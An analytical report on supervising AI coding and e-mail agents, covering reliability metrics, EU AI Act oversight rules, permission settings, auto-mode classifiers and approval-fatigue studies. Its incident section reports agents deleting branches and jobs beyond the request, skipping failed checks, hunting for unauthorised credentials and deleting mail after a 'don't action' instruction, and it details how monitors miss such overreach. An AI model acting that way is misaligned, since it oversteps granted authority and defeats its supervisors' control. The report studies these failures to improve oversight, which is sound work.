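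One of the measures of consistency is particularly useful to a supervisor. Evaluators give the agent the same task several times and record *p*, the share of attempts that succeed. The agent's outcome consistency on that task is:

(2*p* − 1)²

Each task's score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The overall score is the average across tasks.

Suppose one agent always completes the same nine of ten tasks and always fails the tenth, while another completes each of the ten tasks 90% of the time. Both succeed 90% of the time overall, but the first agent has a consistency of 1 and the second has a consistency of 0.64. A supervisor can keep the tenth task away from the first agent and rely on it for the rest. Excluding some of these tasks wouldn't make the second agent more reliable, because it is equally likely to fail at any of them.

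Predictability matters if the supervisor wants the agent to ask for help when it is unsure. Rabanser and colleagues measure how well calibrated the agent's confidence is, and also its discrimination, which is whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. An agent that always reports 90% confidence and succeeds 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the supervisor decide which results to check. A rule such as "ask me if you're less than 80% sure" is useful only if the agent discriminates well.

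The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general assistant tasks and a customer service simulation. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved in the customer service simulation but not on the assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Consistency was still low in all the models.

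Many models also remained sensitive to how an instruction was worded, for example "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", though the newest generally did modestly better. The shop's 60 clean column additions may all have come from one engineer who writes careful requests, which would make them weaker evidence of what the agent will do for everybody else.

For safety, the profile combines how often the agent breaks a rule with how much harm it does when that happens:

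safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity)

Rabanser and colleagues leave the safety score out of their overall measure of reliability because an average could hide rare disasters, but the safety score can hide them too. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a serious one has a severity of 1, so an agent that commits minor violations on 4% of tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits serious violations on 1%. An online shop might accept the first agent but not the second, so it still needs its own limit on harm.

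Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations could set minimum scores that an agent must reach before it moves from a trial to real work, with stricter requirements for agents that work unattended. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable without that review. This seems right, and a profile is a better basis for delegation than a success rate, but it describes only how an agent performed on a particular set of tests. Neither set of tests contained the shop's migrations, so the engineers would have to repeat the measurements on their own test copy.

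### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

However good the evidence is, a supervisor will sometimes have a reason to reject a particular result. European law will guarantee that supervisors can do so for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including some used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, as amended in July 2026, requires that the people who oversee such a system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, and stop it safely. They must also be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. For example, an employer could not give recruiters a screening tool without a way to reject its result for an individual applicant.

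Article 14 doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, sets a starting date of 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A coding agent that writes migrations for an online shop probably isn't high-risk under the Act.

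Article 14 gives overseers a power but mostly leaves others to work out when they should use it. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context, which is sensible but vague. But the rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, is as definite as "an engineer reads every migration that moves existing data". At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless this is disproportionate under EU or national law for policing, border control, migration or asylum.

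More detailed standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide to the timetable that its research service updated in October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk AI, the one on quality management. Regulators will also have to decide how to test whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist could confirm that a system has a stop button, but finding out whether people press it when they should would take an experiment.

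### What developers ask of the agent

A boundary is easier to maintain if the agent notices when it has reached that boundary and reports honestly what it has done. Anthropic and OpenAI have published documents describing how they want their models to behave.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train its Claude models, aims for an AI that people can rightly trust given the evidence available to them. This standard is demanding because a supervisor may be unable to see Claude's good reasons for an action. An agent that is sure a table is unused should still ask before deleting it if the supervisor can't confirm that it is unused. The constitution also lists staying within the scope of one's task and authority as a habit of a good professional.

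Under its constitution, Claude should be calibrated as well as truthful. Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes the constitution's argument that as AIs become more capable than humans, people need to be able to trust what AIs tell them about themselves and the world. When Claude's aims conflict, it should generally put safety first, which includes not undermining appropriate human oversight.

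OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Its announcement *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) introduces a version organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Another value is honesty and transparency, which requires models to be truthful about what they know, what they do and what they are uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that the company had already added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August.

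An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), comes closest to the database statement. It calls for the assistant and the user to share a clear understanding of the assistant's "scope of autonomy" in long or complex tasks. The scope covers which intermediate goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must pause for clarification or approval. When the scope ends, the assistant must stop unless somebody renews its permission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 version with its predecessor and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

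Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The database statement would have the same fault if its only example of a forbidden action were deleting every order. A better example would be a migration that adds a column and fills it with values from an old one. An engineer should read that migration because it also copies existing data.

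These documents state what the companies want, and the models don't always behave that way. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution*, the post that introduced the document, acknowledges that Claude's outputs might not always match its ideals. The constitution also doesn't fully fit some of the company's specialised models. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that current models are prone to overconfidence even when they have the facts wrong. An agent's warning is therefore a good reason to check its work, but the work may need checking even without one. Some checks, such as counting the orders before and after a migration, don't depend on the agent being honest about its doubts.

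### Cases that nobody listed

No explicit list of when a supervisor relies on an agent is ever complete. Sooner or later the agent will try to do something nobody thought of, such as rebuild a damaged index. This is a reason to choose a default rule carefully, but it doesn't justify going back to "I trust the agent".

The supervisor can let the agent do anything that isn't forbidden, or have it ask before doing anything that isn't explicitly allowed. Computer security specialists have long preferred to list what is permitted. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the classic argument for this in 1975. If somebody forgets to permit a legitimate action, the system blocks it and a user soon complains, but a forgotten prohibition lets a dangerous action through, and perhaps nobody notices until it has done damage.

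Asking for approval also takes effort. Suppose each request takes the supervisor 1 unit of effort, and the coding agent takes 1,000 actions a week. Of these, 50 aren't on any list, and 1 in 100 of those unlisted actions would do harm.

- If everything is allowed unless forbidden, the supervisor spends nothing on requests, but the agent does something harmful about once every two weeks.
- If the agent asks unless an action is allowed, the supervisor spends 50 units a week. A supervisor who catches every harmful action comes out ahead if each one would have cost more than 100 units. One who catches only half of them needs the cost to be above 200.

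The burden of asking should fall over time. If 40 of the 50 unlisted actions turn out to be harmless and recur every week, the supervisor can add them to the list of allowed actions and answer only 10 requests. Asking is then worthwhile for a perfect checker if a harmful action does more than 20 units of damage. A list of forbidden actions can also improve, but often only after something has gone wrong.

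Frequent requests may also lead people to approve them without reading them. Feng and colleagues call this rubber stamping and treat how to prevent it as an open question. How often it happens with real agents depends partly on their permission settings.

A request also needs a rule for what happens if the supervisor doesn't answer. In later versions of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the computer at level 5 acts only if a person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. Level 6 is faster, but a deletion may go ahead because the supervisor was in a meeting and didn't see the request.

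*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) describes a compromise between the two defaults. The agent has a "delegation envelope", the set of actions it may take on its own authority. At the envelope's boundary it asks, and outside the envelope it either refers the matter to somebody else or does nothing. An agent will often be unsure whether an action is inside, so the confidence it needs rises with the severity of the action. Being 90% sure that it has permission might be enough to rename a column on the test copy but not to empty a table of orders.

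None of these rules helps if a permission is too broad. Permission to run the tests also permits whatever the tests do, and a badly written test might empty a table. Permissions are safer if they limit an action's effects as well as naming the command. For example, a supervisor could allow the agent to run tests only from an account that can't reach the live database.

With that protection in place, the shop's own default looks too strict. On the test copy, the agent can lose somebody half a day's work at most, so the supervisor could let it take unlisted actions there and have it ask only before doing anything that affects live orders.

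## Deployed AI agents: permission settings and how people use them

Coding agents let a supervisor turn part of a written trust boundary into permission settings, which the software enforces whatever the model tries to do. Vendors also record how people use those settings in their own work, rather than on an experimenter's task. Most of the published figures come from Anthropic and concern its coding agent, Claude Code.

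### Setting boundaries in Claude Code

The basic control in Claude Code is the permission prompt, a request for approval before the agent takes an action. In Manual mode, a prompt appears before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. A supervisor can approve the action once, refuse it, or approve it and turn off prompts for similar actions. For a command, the last option saves an allow rule that also applies in later sessions on the same project.

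Supervisors can also write their own rules. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so an allow rule can't make an exception to a deny rule. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code enforces these rules, not the model. An instruction such as "don't touch the live database" influences what the model attempts, but a deny rule can stop the attempt.

The settings for the online shop with the orders database might look like this. The last four rows apply in auto mode, where a second model, the classifier, evaluates actions in the supervisor's place.

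| Setting | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allow rule | The agent acts without asking | Run the test suite |
| Ask rule | A person must approve, even in auto mode | Send changes to the team's shared repository |
| Deny rule | Claude Code refuses in every mode | Open the live database's administration tool |
| Trusted places | The classifier treats these as inside the company | The shop's own repositories and test servers |
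| Soft block rule | The classifier blocks the action unless the supervisor specifically asks for it | Delete rows from the test copy |
| Exception | The classifier allows something a soft block rule would stop | Rebuild the test copy from a backup |
| Hard block rule | The classifier never approves the action | Send customers' details outside the company |

Allow, ask and deny rules match the text of a command, so they may not catch the same program started in a slightly different way. The shop should therefore still give the agent an account that can't reach the live database. The classifier's settings are written in ordinary sentences, and Anthropic advises writing them as if describing the company's systems to a new engineer. The classifier treats only the project folder and the remote repositories already linked to it as trusted until the supervisor lists other places.

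In auto mode, the agent can edit most files inside the project folder without approval, because version control lets people review the changes afterwards. It can therefore write a migration without approval, but the classifier blocks running one in production by default. Saying that "the agent may do migrations" leaves out this difference.

A supervisor can also state a boundary in conversation. If they write "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier blocks deployments until they lift the restriction. But Claude Code doesn't store this as a rule, and in a long session it may lose the message when it shortens the conversation to save space. Permission given in conversation is deliberately narrow, so the supervisor has to name the action and what makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers that action once.

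The shop would still need its written statement, because these settings record what the agent may do but have no obvious place for the evidence behind a rule or the date of the next review.

### Auto mode

When the agent proposes an action in auto mode, Claude Code first looks for a rule that covers it. If there is none, the program lets the agent read files and edit the project, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. It also suspends any allow rule broad enough to let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

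The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue.

Auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and the supervisor gets permission prompts again. Users can't change either threshold. Approving the prompted action restarts auto mode. The pause resembles the return of control in the shop's statement, except that it depends on the number of blocks rather than signs of damage, so a single destructive command that the classifier wrongly allows won't trigger it. If the agent is running unattended, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues with the rest of its work.

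Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gives results for an early version. The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter errs towards blocking, and a slower stage reconsiders whatever the filter flags.

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The first column comes from 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff. The second comes from only 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its user had authorised, so the true miss rate for the two stages together could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. By adding the second stage, Anthropic accepted more misses to cut unnecessary blocks by about 95%.

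Whether 17% is acceptable depends on what the supervisor would do without auto mode. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably worse for someone who already checks every action carefully, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for Team plan customers (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). From 14 August, Anthropic made it the starting mode for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user had chosen another default (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). By 28 September, version 2.1.283 had made it the default for terminal sessions on every plan, according to Aleinikov's *Claude Code Modes Compared* (2026). Sessions still start in Manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health privacy law.

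Supervisors who left their settings unchanged used to get a permission prompt for most actions. A classifier now makes those decisions for them, and they may not have thought about which ones they would want to keep.

### OpenAI's Codex

The permission settings in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, focus more on where the agent can act. *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers of control. The operating system confines the agent to a sandbox, usually the project folder with no network access, and an approval policy determines when the agent must ask to go outside it. By default a person answers these requests, but users can send them to a second agent instead.

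The second agent reviews only requests to leave the sandbox, so it won't catch a bad edit inside the project folder. If it refuses three requests in a row, or ten of the last fifty, Codex stops work on the current instruction. Claude Code goes back to asking the supervisor at a similar point. A user can overrule a refusal, but according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this allows only one retry of exactly the same action, and the second agent may refuse again.

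In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer route four times and stopped to ask a person three times. Under manual approval, people would have answered all 720 requests. The reviewer also caught 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Trębacz and colleagues warn, however, that it can be misled and doesn't guarantee security.

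A sandbox doesn't need to interpret anything, so it can't mistake a vague request for permission, as a classifier can. But it limits only where an agent can act, so a careless migration gets the same freedom as a careful one if both run on the test copy. That is acceptable for the shop because it can rebuild the copy.

### What people approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August announcement. The company reported 93% in March. But users reject 39% of plans, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do before editing anything.

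Many users have also written rules to avoid the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow rule for shell commands, typed commands that let an agent run almost any program on the computer. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every shell command, and that another 43% allow every command that starts a language interpreter such as Python. It isn't clear whether those are percentages of all active users, which would mean nearly everyone with a rule has one this broad, or only of users with a rule, which would mean about half do.

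An interpreter rule allows much more than it appears to. A supervisor who wants to stop approving one Python script might allow every command that begins with "python", which also lets the agent write and run a Python program that deletes files or sends e-mail. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit among a sizeable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI. Someone reading the settings file would think the supervisor trusts the agent with Python, when in practice the rule lets the agent do nearly anything.

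Anthropic suggests that many people approve prompts by reflex. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found support for this in *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadlines, and that software shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference.

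The other reading is that most of the requested actions are safe and people are right to approve them. Automated reviewers also approve nearly everything. OpenAI's approves about 99% of requests, and the classifier at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, blocks around 4%. Both mainly review actions that rules and sandboxes haven't already allowed, so a person who also gets prompts about routine commands might be right to approve an even higher share.

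The approval rate, like other counts of reliance, doesn't show whether people stopped the right actions. A supervisor who refuses the 30 most dangerous of 1,000 requests has the same 97% approval rate as one who refuses 30 harmless ones.

Some supervisors may read a permission prompt and still be unable to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. For instance, a request to run a setup script shows the script's name but not what the script will do. Full automatic approval contributed to 80 reports, and better prompts would not have helped those users.

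The figure for plans suggests that people still pay some attention, but it isn't directly comparable. Refusing a plan is the normal way to ask for changes, since the button reads "No, keep planning". Supervisors also care more about the decisions in a plan. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that people make around 70% of decisions about what to do but only 20% of decisions about how to do it. Someone might reject a plan because they want a different feature, even if they're sure the agent could build the one it proposed.

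### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To find out whether people would approve a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on a coding task. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

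Testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. It allowed only 6 that testers had refused. Requiring approval from both the classifier and the tired testers would have raised the share caught only slightly, from 89.0% to 89.6%.

People also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If people who clicked quickly also got through more prompts, some of this decline would be due to differences between people, not fatigue. But the decline fits what Salerno's interviewees said about themselves, and the classifier's performance stayed level regardless of session length.

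These results make it much more plausible that users approve prompts out of habit. Real users refuse about 3% of all prompts, so someone who refused at that rate without looking would catch about 3% of dangerous commands. The testers caught more than that at first, which suggests that some were still reading the prompts, but by the end of long sessions they caught close to 3%. The comparison is rough because the testers were different people from the users and may have refused ordinary prompts more or less often.

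In a test environment, supervisors have none of their own work at stake. The testers had no customers, familiar code or orders to lose, so a deleted file would have mattered little to them. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. A tester who saw the study that way might reasonably have approved a risky command. An engineer with a live database would probably catch more than 13.6%, but would need to catch more than six times that share to match the classifier.

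Anthropic also designed the study and sells the product that did well in it. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent software developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't lead to safe behaviour. He points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm, which would help whoever does the approving.

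People did much better in an independent experiment with different conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of e-mail, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action blocked an average of 59.6% of those seven. Most of these participants allowed one of the seven, a harmless call to the airport. Excluding that call, they blocked about 68%.

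Yan's participants read plain descriptions instead of commands and answered only 18 prompts, more than a third of which involved an unauthorised action. The testers saw one dangerous command in a session of routine ones. So people can judge permission requests reasonably well if the requests are clear and few and refusal is often the right answer, but coding agents in Manual mode rarely offer those conditions.

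Another group in Yan's study set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The share of unauthorised activity this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who approved each action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an unauthorised action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. Yan assigned some late recruits only to this group, so the comparison isn't fully random. Even so, it shows a weakness in trust boundaries that consist mostly of "ask" rules. These rules postpone the decision, so they help only if the supervisor considers each request properly when it arrives.

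This matters when auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row. Something may well be wrong by then, and the decision passes to a person who normally approves 97% of requests. People might pay more attention to a prompt that appears only after several blocks than to their fiftieth routine one, but the testers' results don't show whether they would.

Anthropic also studied sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It had a model grade them for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, and found such harm in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But people chose their own mode. If supervisors kept manual approval for their most dangerous jobs, as a sensible trust boundary might require, those sessions would contain more harm even with good review.

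### Experience and interruptions

Supervisors approve fewer individual actions as they gain experience, but they interrupt the agent more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which predates auto mode, reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. People with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn is the work the agent does from a user's message until it stops.

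Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, rising automatic approval doesn't mean people have given up oversight.

That is plausible, but the figures don't show that people are good at choosing when to step in. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the user already had enough help. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input whatever the supervisor thinks of the agent.

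Some of the change may reflect who keeps using the product. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time it was published had averaged about five a day. People who trusted the agent less, or found it less useful, may have stopped long before reaching 750 sessions. The original default settings also required manual approval, so some users may have taken time to find the setting they had wanted from the start.

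None of this is clear evidence of situation-specific trust. A 40% rate could mean that every experienced user turns on automatic approval for the two jobs in five that suit it. It could equally mean that two users in five leave it on for everything and the rest never use it, which would show a difference in general trust between the two groups. To tell which is happening, Anthropic would need to compare the same person's choices across different kinds of work, such as routine edits and migrations.

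In Anthropic's data on other companies' agents built with Claude, the tasks that were probably hardest for the agent got less human attention per action. People had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on the most complex. These are upper bounds, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as involving a human when none was involved. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many steps, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users.

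Salerno and colleagues' survey gives better evidence that people distinguish between situations, though it relies on what they report. Almost all respondents (98.1%) were more comfortable granting read-only access, 76.6% looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 56.1% said they would never let an agent act with full administrator rights. But 31.8% also said they watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable, and time pressure can make people ignore these distinctions altogether. One interviewee described shipping code without reading it because it was due in three hours.

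Interruption works for a long series of edits, because a supervisor who notices a mistake can stop the agent and restore the old files, but it's little use against a command that empties a database table in a second. A supervisor who moves from approving actions to watching them should therefore still require approval before deletions.

The agent's questions are another check. In Anthropic's February data, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Auto mode, however, encourages the agent to keep working without asking. Because auto mode is now the default, the supervisor may never have chosen to turn off permission prompts, so a session without them is much weaker evidence of trust than it was in February.

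## Incident reports: what happens when trust is stated vaguely

In several well-documented incidents where an automated system did something its supervisor hadn't expected, part of the trouble was that nobody had stated clearly what they trusted the system to do, or that a clear statement had stopped having any effect.

Readers can learn from these reports how a failure happened, but not how common it is, because hardly anyone writes up a vague request that turned out fine. Suppose supervisors make nine vague requests for every precise one, and both kinds cause harm equally often. Nine in ten incidents would then follow a vague request, even though the vagueness made no difference. Hindsight is also misleading. Once an agent has deleted the wrong thing, it's obvious which detail the request should have contained, but the supervisor may have had no reason to think of it beforehand. Most incidents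 also have other causes, so better wording might not have prevented them.

### Requests that left something out

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases where its agents misbehaved, and has published examples adapted from it. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a code base. Developers have local branches on their own computers and remote ones on a shared server. The agent listed the remote branches, selected a group by pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the local ones.

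In another example, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent looked up the jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, even though it could have belonged to somebody else.

The first request doesn't specify where the branches are or which ones count as old. The second specifies the action but not which job to cancel. Either request would probably be fine between colleagues, because a colleague would know what was meant or would ask. These agents guessed, and acted before their users could correct them.

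Requests can also leave out the method. One agent was deploying software when an automatic check failed, so it tried again with an option that skipped the check. Another lacked the right credentials for a task and began searching configuration files for others it could use. Supervisors can't list every method they would object to, and they use an agent largely so that it will choose the method. But they can rule out whole groups of methods, for example by saying "don't skip checks, and don't use credentials I haven't given you".

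Anthropic blames such incidents on the model being overeager, but the request can also be at fault. A more cautious agent would have asked which branches the user meant, and a more exact request would have made the question unnecessary. A supervisor can change the request today, whereas changing the model is up to its developer. The easiest improvement is often to ask for a list first: "Show me which branches you would delete, and wait."

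Adding a second AI as a reviewer doesn't fully solve the problem. Auto mode's early classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach, and in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had taken a loose request as consent. For example, it could treat "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission to force-push, which can overwrite the history of a shared branch. It could also treat approval of one action as approval of a similar one later.

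The classifier made these mistakes even though its instructions require it to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no version that fixed the problem without doing more harm than good.

This finding shows that even a classifier meant mainly to check for permission can read it into words that don't give it, but the numbers are small. Seventeen per cent of 52 is about nine actions, so "most" of the misses may mean only five or six. Anthropic collected the 52 from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which might be harder for the classifier to catch too. The figure also doesn't show how often vague requests lead to overreach, because the agent had overreached in all 52 cases.

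Anthropic's log also includes agents that attempted migrations on a live database. For the online shop with the orders database, "tidy up the old tables" would be a risky request because it doesn't specify which copy of the database to use or what counts as old. A safer request would be "On the test copy, list the tables that no code refers to. Don't delete any of them."

### Trust carried from a test inbox to a real one

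Agents sometimes cross a boundary that the supervisor has stated clearly. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had an OpenClaw agent look through her e-mail and suggest what to archive or delete. She had told it "don't action until I tell you to", according to her post about the incident, which Willison (2026) reproduces. The agent began deleting mail without waiting.

Yue had first tried the agent on a test inbox, where it worked for weeks, according to Goldman (2026) in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*. Goldman reports that Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake" and that the agent deleted her entire inbox. The screenshot Willison describes suggests that it deleted less, since one command moved to the trash all mail older than 15 February that wasn't on a list to keep. Yue sent three messages between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. telling the agent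 to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer it was working from.

Yue says that her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. Compaction means condensing what has happened so far in a session into a summary. Agents do this in long sessions because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once.

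If that is right, the test inbox gave her good evidence of whether the agent sorted mail sensibly and waited for approval in short sessions, but not of whether it would still wait after compaction. More weeks of testing on the same small inbox wouldn't have helped. Both jobs looked like "sorting e-mail", but the difference that mattered was whether compaction occurred.

Trying an agent somewhere harmless is still sensible, but the trial needs to resemble the real job in the ways that could matter. These are hard to guess in advance, so a copy of the real inbox would have been a better test than a small inbox. Yue could also have given the agent access that let it read her real mail but not delete it. The agent then couldn't have deleted anything, even after her instruction was lost. Boundaries that a supervisor states only in conversation with Claude Code can also be lost, and no technical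 limit enforces them.

Compaction can lose old instructions, but Yue's messages telling the agent to stop were new, so it can't explain why they failed. One of the agent's commands included a note to keep looping until everything old was gone, so the agent may have been partway through a series of commands and not got to the messages in time. Whatever the reason, a supervisor needs a way to stop an agent that doesn't depend on the agent reading a message. They should also check that it works from wherever they will be and on the device they will have, which for Yue was her phone.

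This is one person's account of one incident, and it probably became news partly because of her job. We can't tell from it how many people have had OpenClaw sort a large inbox without trouble. But one case is enough to show that a precise instruction can fail if it doesn't stay in force.

### A change of mode that nobody noticed

A system can also become less reliable while its supervisors trust it as much as before. This happened on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which Lee and See cite as an example of misuse. The ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board, and ran aground near Nantucket Island the following night. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

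The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the accident to the ship's GPS antenna cable, which came loose about 52 minutes after departure. Without satellite data, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading. These estimates didn't allow for the wind and sea, which pushed the ship steadily to the west-southwest. When the ship ran aground, it was about 17 nautical miles from where the officers thought it was.

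Lee and See say that the error went unnoticed for 24 hours, but it lasted longer. The receiver first lost the satellites at about 12:52 on 9 June and the ship grounded at about 22:25 on 10 June, which is roughly 33 and a half hours. (The NTSB writes "more than 34 hours", which fits the time since the ship left the pier.)

The officers knew that the GPS position sometimes became unreliable for a few minutes, which they called "chopping". When this happened, the map on the radar screen jumped around and the autopilot usually sounded a loud alarm. Their trust varied with conditions, but they had learned to recognise only one kind of failure. On this voyage, their trust lacked temporal specificity because it stayed the same when the receiver's accuracy changed.

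The autopilot sounded the loud alarm only if its own dead-reckoning estimate differed from the GPS receiver's position by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both estimates came from the same speed and compass readings, so they agreed almost perfectly even though both were wrong.

The crew had other chances to discover the error:

| Sign or check | Why it didn't reveal the error in time |
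|---|---|
| Alarm on the GPS receiver | It lasted one second, and the receiver was in the chart room behind the main console. |
| "SOL" and "DR" on the receiver's display | The letters were very small, and officers read the coordinates without noticing them. |
| Hourly positions on the chart | The officers took them from the same GPS receiver. |
| First buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes | The chief officer saw a different buoy on radar at about the expected time and place. |
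| Second buoy | The second officer didn't see it, but told the ship's master that he had. |
| Depth alarm | It was still at its harbour setting of 0 metres instead of 3. |
| Lookouts' reports of unexpected lights and discoloured water | The second officer acknowledged them but did nothing. |

The clearest case of a vague instruction is the master's requirement that officers plot the ship's position by hand every hour. This was apparently meant as a check on the automation, but the officers copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver instead of using an independent source, so the chart agreed with the map on the screen and everything seemed in order.

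A more precise order would have told them to compare the GPS with Loran-C, an older radio navigation system also on board, and to call the master whenever the two differed by more than two miles. In the open sea near Bermuda, the two normally agreed to within a mile. If the ship drifted at a steady rate, the error grew by about half a mile an hour, so these checks would have exposed it within about six hours, with more than a day to spare. The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems twice on the last afternoon and found a difference of about a mile. The NTSB nevertheless concluded that deliberate cross-checking wasn't taking place, since regular comparisons should have revealed the error.

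Clear orders alone wouldn't have been enough. The second officer broke the master's standing order to report any failure to see an expected buoy, and later testified that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". The NTSB also blamed the cruise line for training its officers poorly, and found faults in the equipment's design and the procedures for using it. For example, the receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's makers hadn't programmed it to check for that mark. Because the NTSB names several causes, we can't tell from this accident how much a better statement of trust would have helped.

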